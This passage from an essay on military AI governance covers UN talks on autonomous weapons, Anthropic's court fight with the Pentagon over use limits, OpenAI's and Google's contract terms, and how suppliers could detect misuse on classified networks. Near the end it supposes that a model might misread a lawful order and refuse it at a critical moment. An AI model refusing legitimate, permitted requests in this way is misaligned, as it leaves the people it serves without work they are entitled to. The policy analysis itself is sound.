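Davidovic reads the requirement more strictly, because she thinks an agent that takes over data fusion leaves too little to the commander's judgment. The purpose stated in the draft gives her reading some support, since an officer can hardly ensure that an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians if he has no independent reason to believe the report about who is there. But a purpose is weaker than a rule, and a government that wanted to automate its analysis could reply that the experts were only negotiating about weapons.

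In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) identifies the same weakness in rules that require a "human in the loop". She argues that they concentrate on the end of the process and divert attention from earlier stages, such as preparing and processing data. She prefers to follow human choices across the whole life of a system, from research to review after use. This would include the engineer who set the threshold for calling a building empty. It would also spread control over so many people that a rule would have to state who must make each judgment.

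On November 21, 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts keep the draft's focus, the text will cover intelligence analysis only where it informs the use of an autonomous weapon.

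The UN General Assembly opened a wider discussion in December 2024, when it adopted its first resolution on military AI in general. States held exchanges on the subject in June 2026. Before those exchanges, Human Rights Watch warned that the protection of civilians could gradually weaken as states come to treat a probability as a legal assessment. These discussions already cover decision support, so a rule on analysis would fit better in them than in a weapons treaty.

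### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can refuse to supply their models for particular uses, and one such refusal led to a court case. In early 2026, Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

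The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in a statement that February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better models could resolve. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because he thought it incompatible with democratic values, and that objection would remain even if models became more accurate.

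After Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The Pentagon issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

In August, a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both decisions can stand because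 they concern different laws, so Anthropic remains subject to the designation that the appeals court upheld.

The dispute was mostly about matters other than battlefield analysis. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped Claude from drafting the assessment of the warehouse or estimating how many people were inside. The surveillance limit rules out one analytic task, the bulk analysis of Americans, but it would not protect the woman in the occupied town or anyone in Gaza.

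### The terms OpenAI and Google accept

OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. It reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026, as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. In its published account, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI names three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the kind a social credit system would make.

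These limits look at least as strict as Anthropic's, but the contract wording that OpenAI published is more permissive than the summary. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and from making other high-stakes decisions only where those authorities require human approval. The Pentagon's weapons directive does not require an operator to approve each attack, and no published American rule requires a person to approve an intelligence assessment. The limit on high-stakes decisions may therefore add little for analysts.

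OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so that a later change would not loosen the limits. If that is right, the wording could keep a standard in place after the government abandons it, but only a standard that the government had already required.

In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It dropped those exclusions in February 2025 and did not need any outside body's approval to do so. Its newer principles replace them with conditions concerning human oversight, international law and human rights.

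| Company | Limit on weapons | Limit on surveillance | Limit on analysis abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (assurances sought, 2026) | No autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance of Americans | None among the assurances |
| OpenAI (agreement of February 2026) | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | No mass domestic surveillance | None beyond existing rules |
| Google (published principles since 2025) | No outright exclusion | No outright exclusion | None |

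### Who may set the limits

The government's best argument is that AI companies lack its democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can hear complaints, but nobody elected the chief executive of an AI company. If each supplier decided which wars or methods it approved of, a few private people could control how a country defends itself.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that declining to sell something is different from governing. A company that says its model is too unreliable for a weapon may know more about the model than the buyer does. Its staff may also think a use is wrong, and people can normally refuse such work even when the customer is an elected government. The government can also buy elsewhere, as it did when Palantir took over Maven after Google left.

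Both arguments have limits. Elections are a weak check on uses that voters cannot see, and Trump ended most of the published rules with one memorandum. A supplier's right to refuse is less simple once an army depends on its product. If the supplier reserves the power to alter or disable a model after a war starts, it seeks continuing influence over military operations, which is more than a right not to sell. The clause on suppliers in Trump's memorandum responds to that danger, which the appeals court took seriously.

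If the government and the supplier agree on a restriction before the contract begins, they avoid much of the problem. The government knows what it is buying, the supplier keeps to its principles, and commanders can plan for what the system will not do. If the two cannot agree, the government may reasonably choose another supplier. Punishing the first supplier for requesting a restriction is harder to justify, because it would also discourage companies from disclosing what their models do badly.

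Even a fair contract is a poor way to set a permanent limit. It covers only one company's model, the parties can renegotiate it, and a competitor may offer the same capability without the limit. If bulk analysis of citizens or automated judgments about acceptable deaths should be off limits, that should hold for every developer, and a legislature can write a rule that applies to all of them.

### What a supplier can see of classified use

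Enforcing a contractual limit also requires someone who can tell when the customer has broken it. A supplier can scan requests and suspend accounts on an ordinary commercial service, but on a classified network it may see nothing unless the government gives its staff clearances and access. Claude reached Maven through Palantir's software, which put another company between Anthropic and the officers.

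OpenAI said it would keep more control by running its models only in the cloud, operating its own safety software there and involving cleared employees. These measures could reveal some breaches but not all, because the same request can serve very different purposes. "Summarise these five reports about a warehouse" may come from an analyst updating a file or from a team choosing that night's targets. Any strike would happen later, through another system, and would not appear in the summary.

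Mass surveillance can be equally hard to recognise from inside. A request to summarise one man's phone records looks like an ordinary investigation. If there are ten thousand such requests in a week, a person would recognise them as mass surveillance only if they could count them and knew whether the people concerned were Americans. If the agency removes the names and nationalities first, even an employee with a security clearance may be unable to tell.

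A supplier can instead train a model to refuse certain requests, which works without anyone monitoring how the model is used. But the model has to recognise what a request is for, and nothing in the warehouse request shows that. The government would also object to a model that might misread a lawful order and refuse it at a bad moment.

More monitoring would help the supplier but make the government more worried about outsiders in its secret systems. An inspector general, who investigates a department from within, could examine the logs and tell the company only whether its terms had been kept. The inspector would need records linking each machine-written assessment to the decisions it informed, and the Pentagon apparently had none for its 2024 strikes in Iraq.
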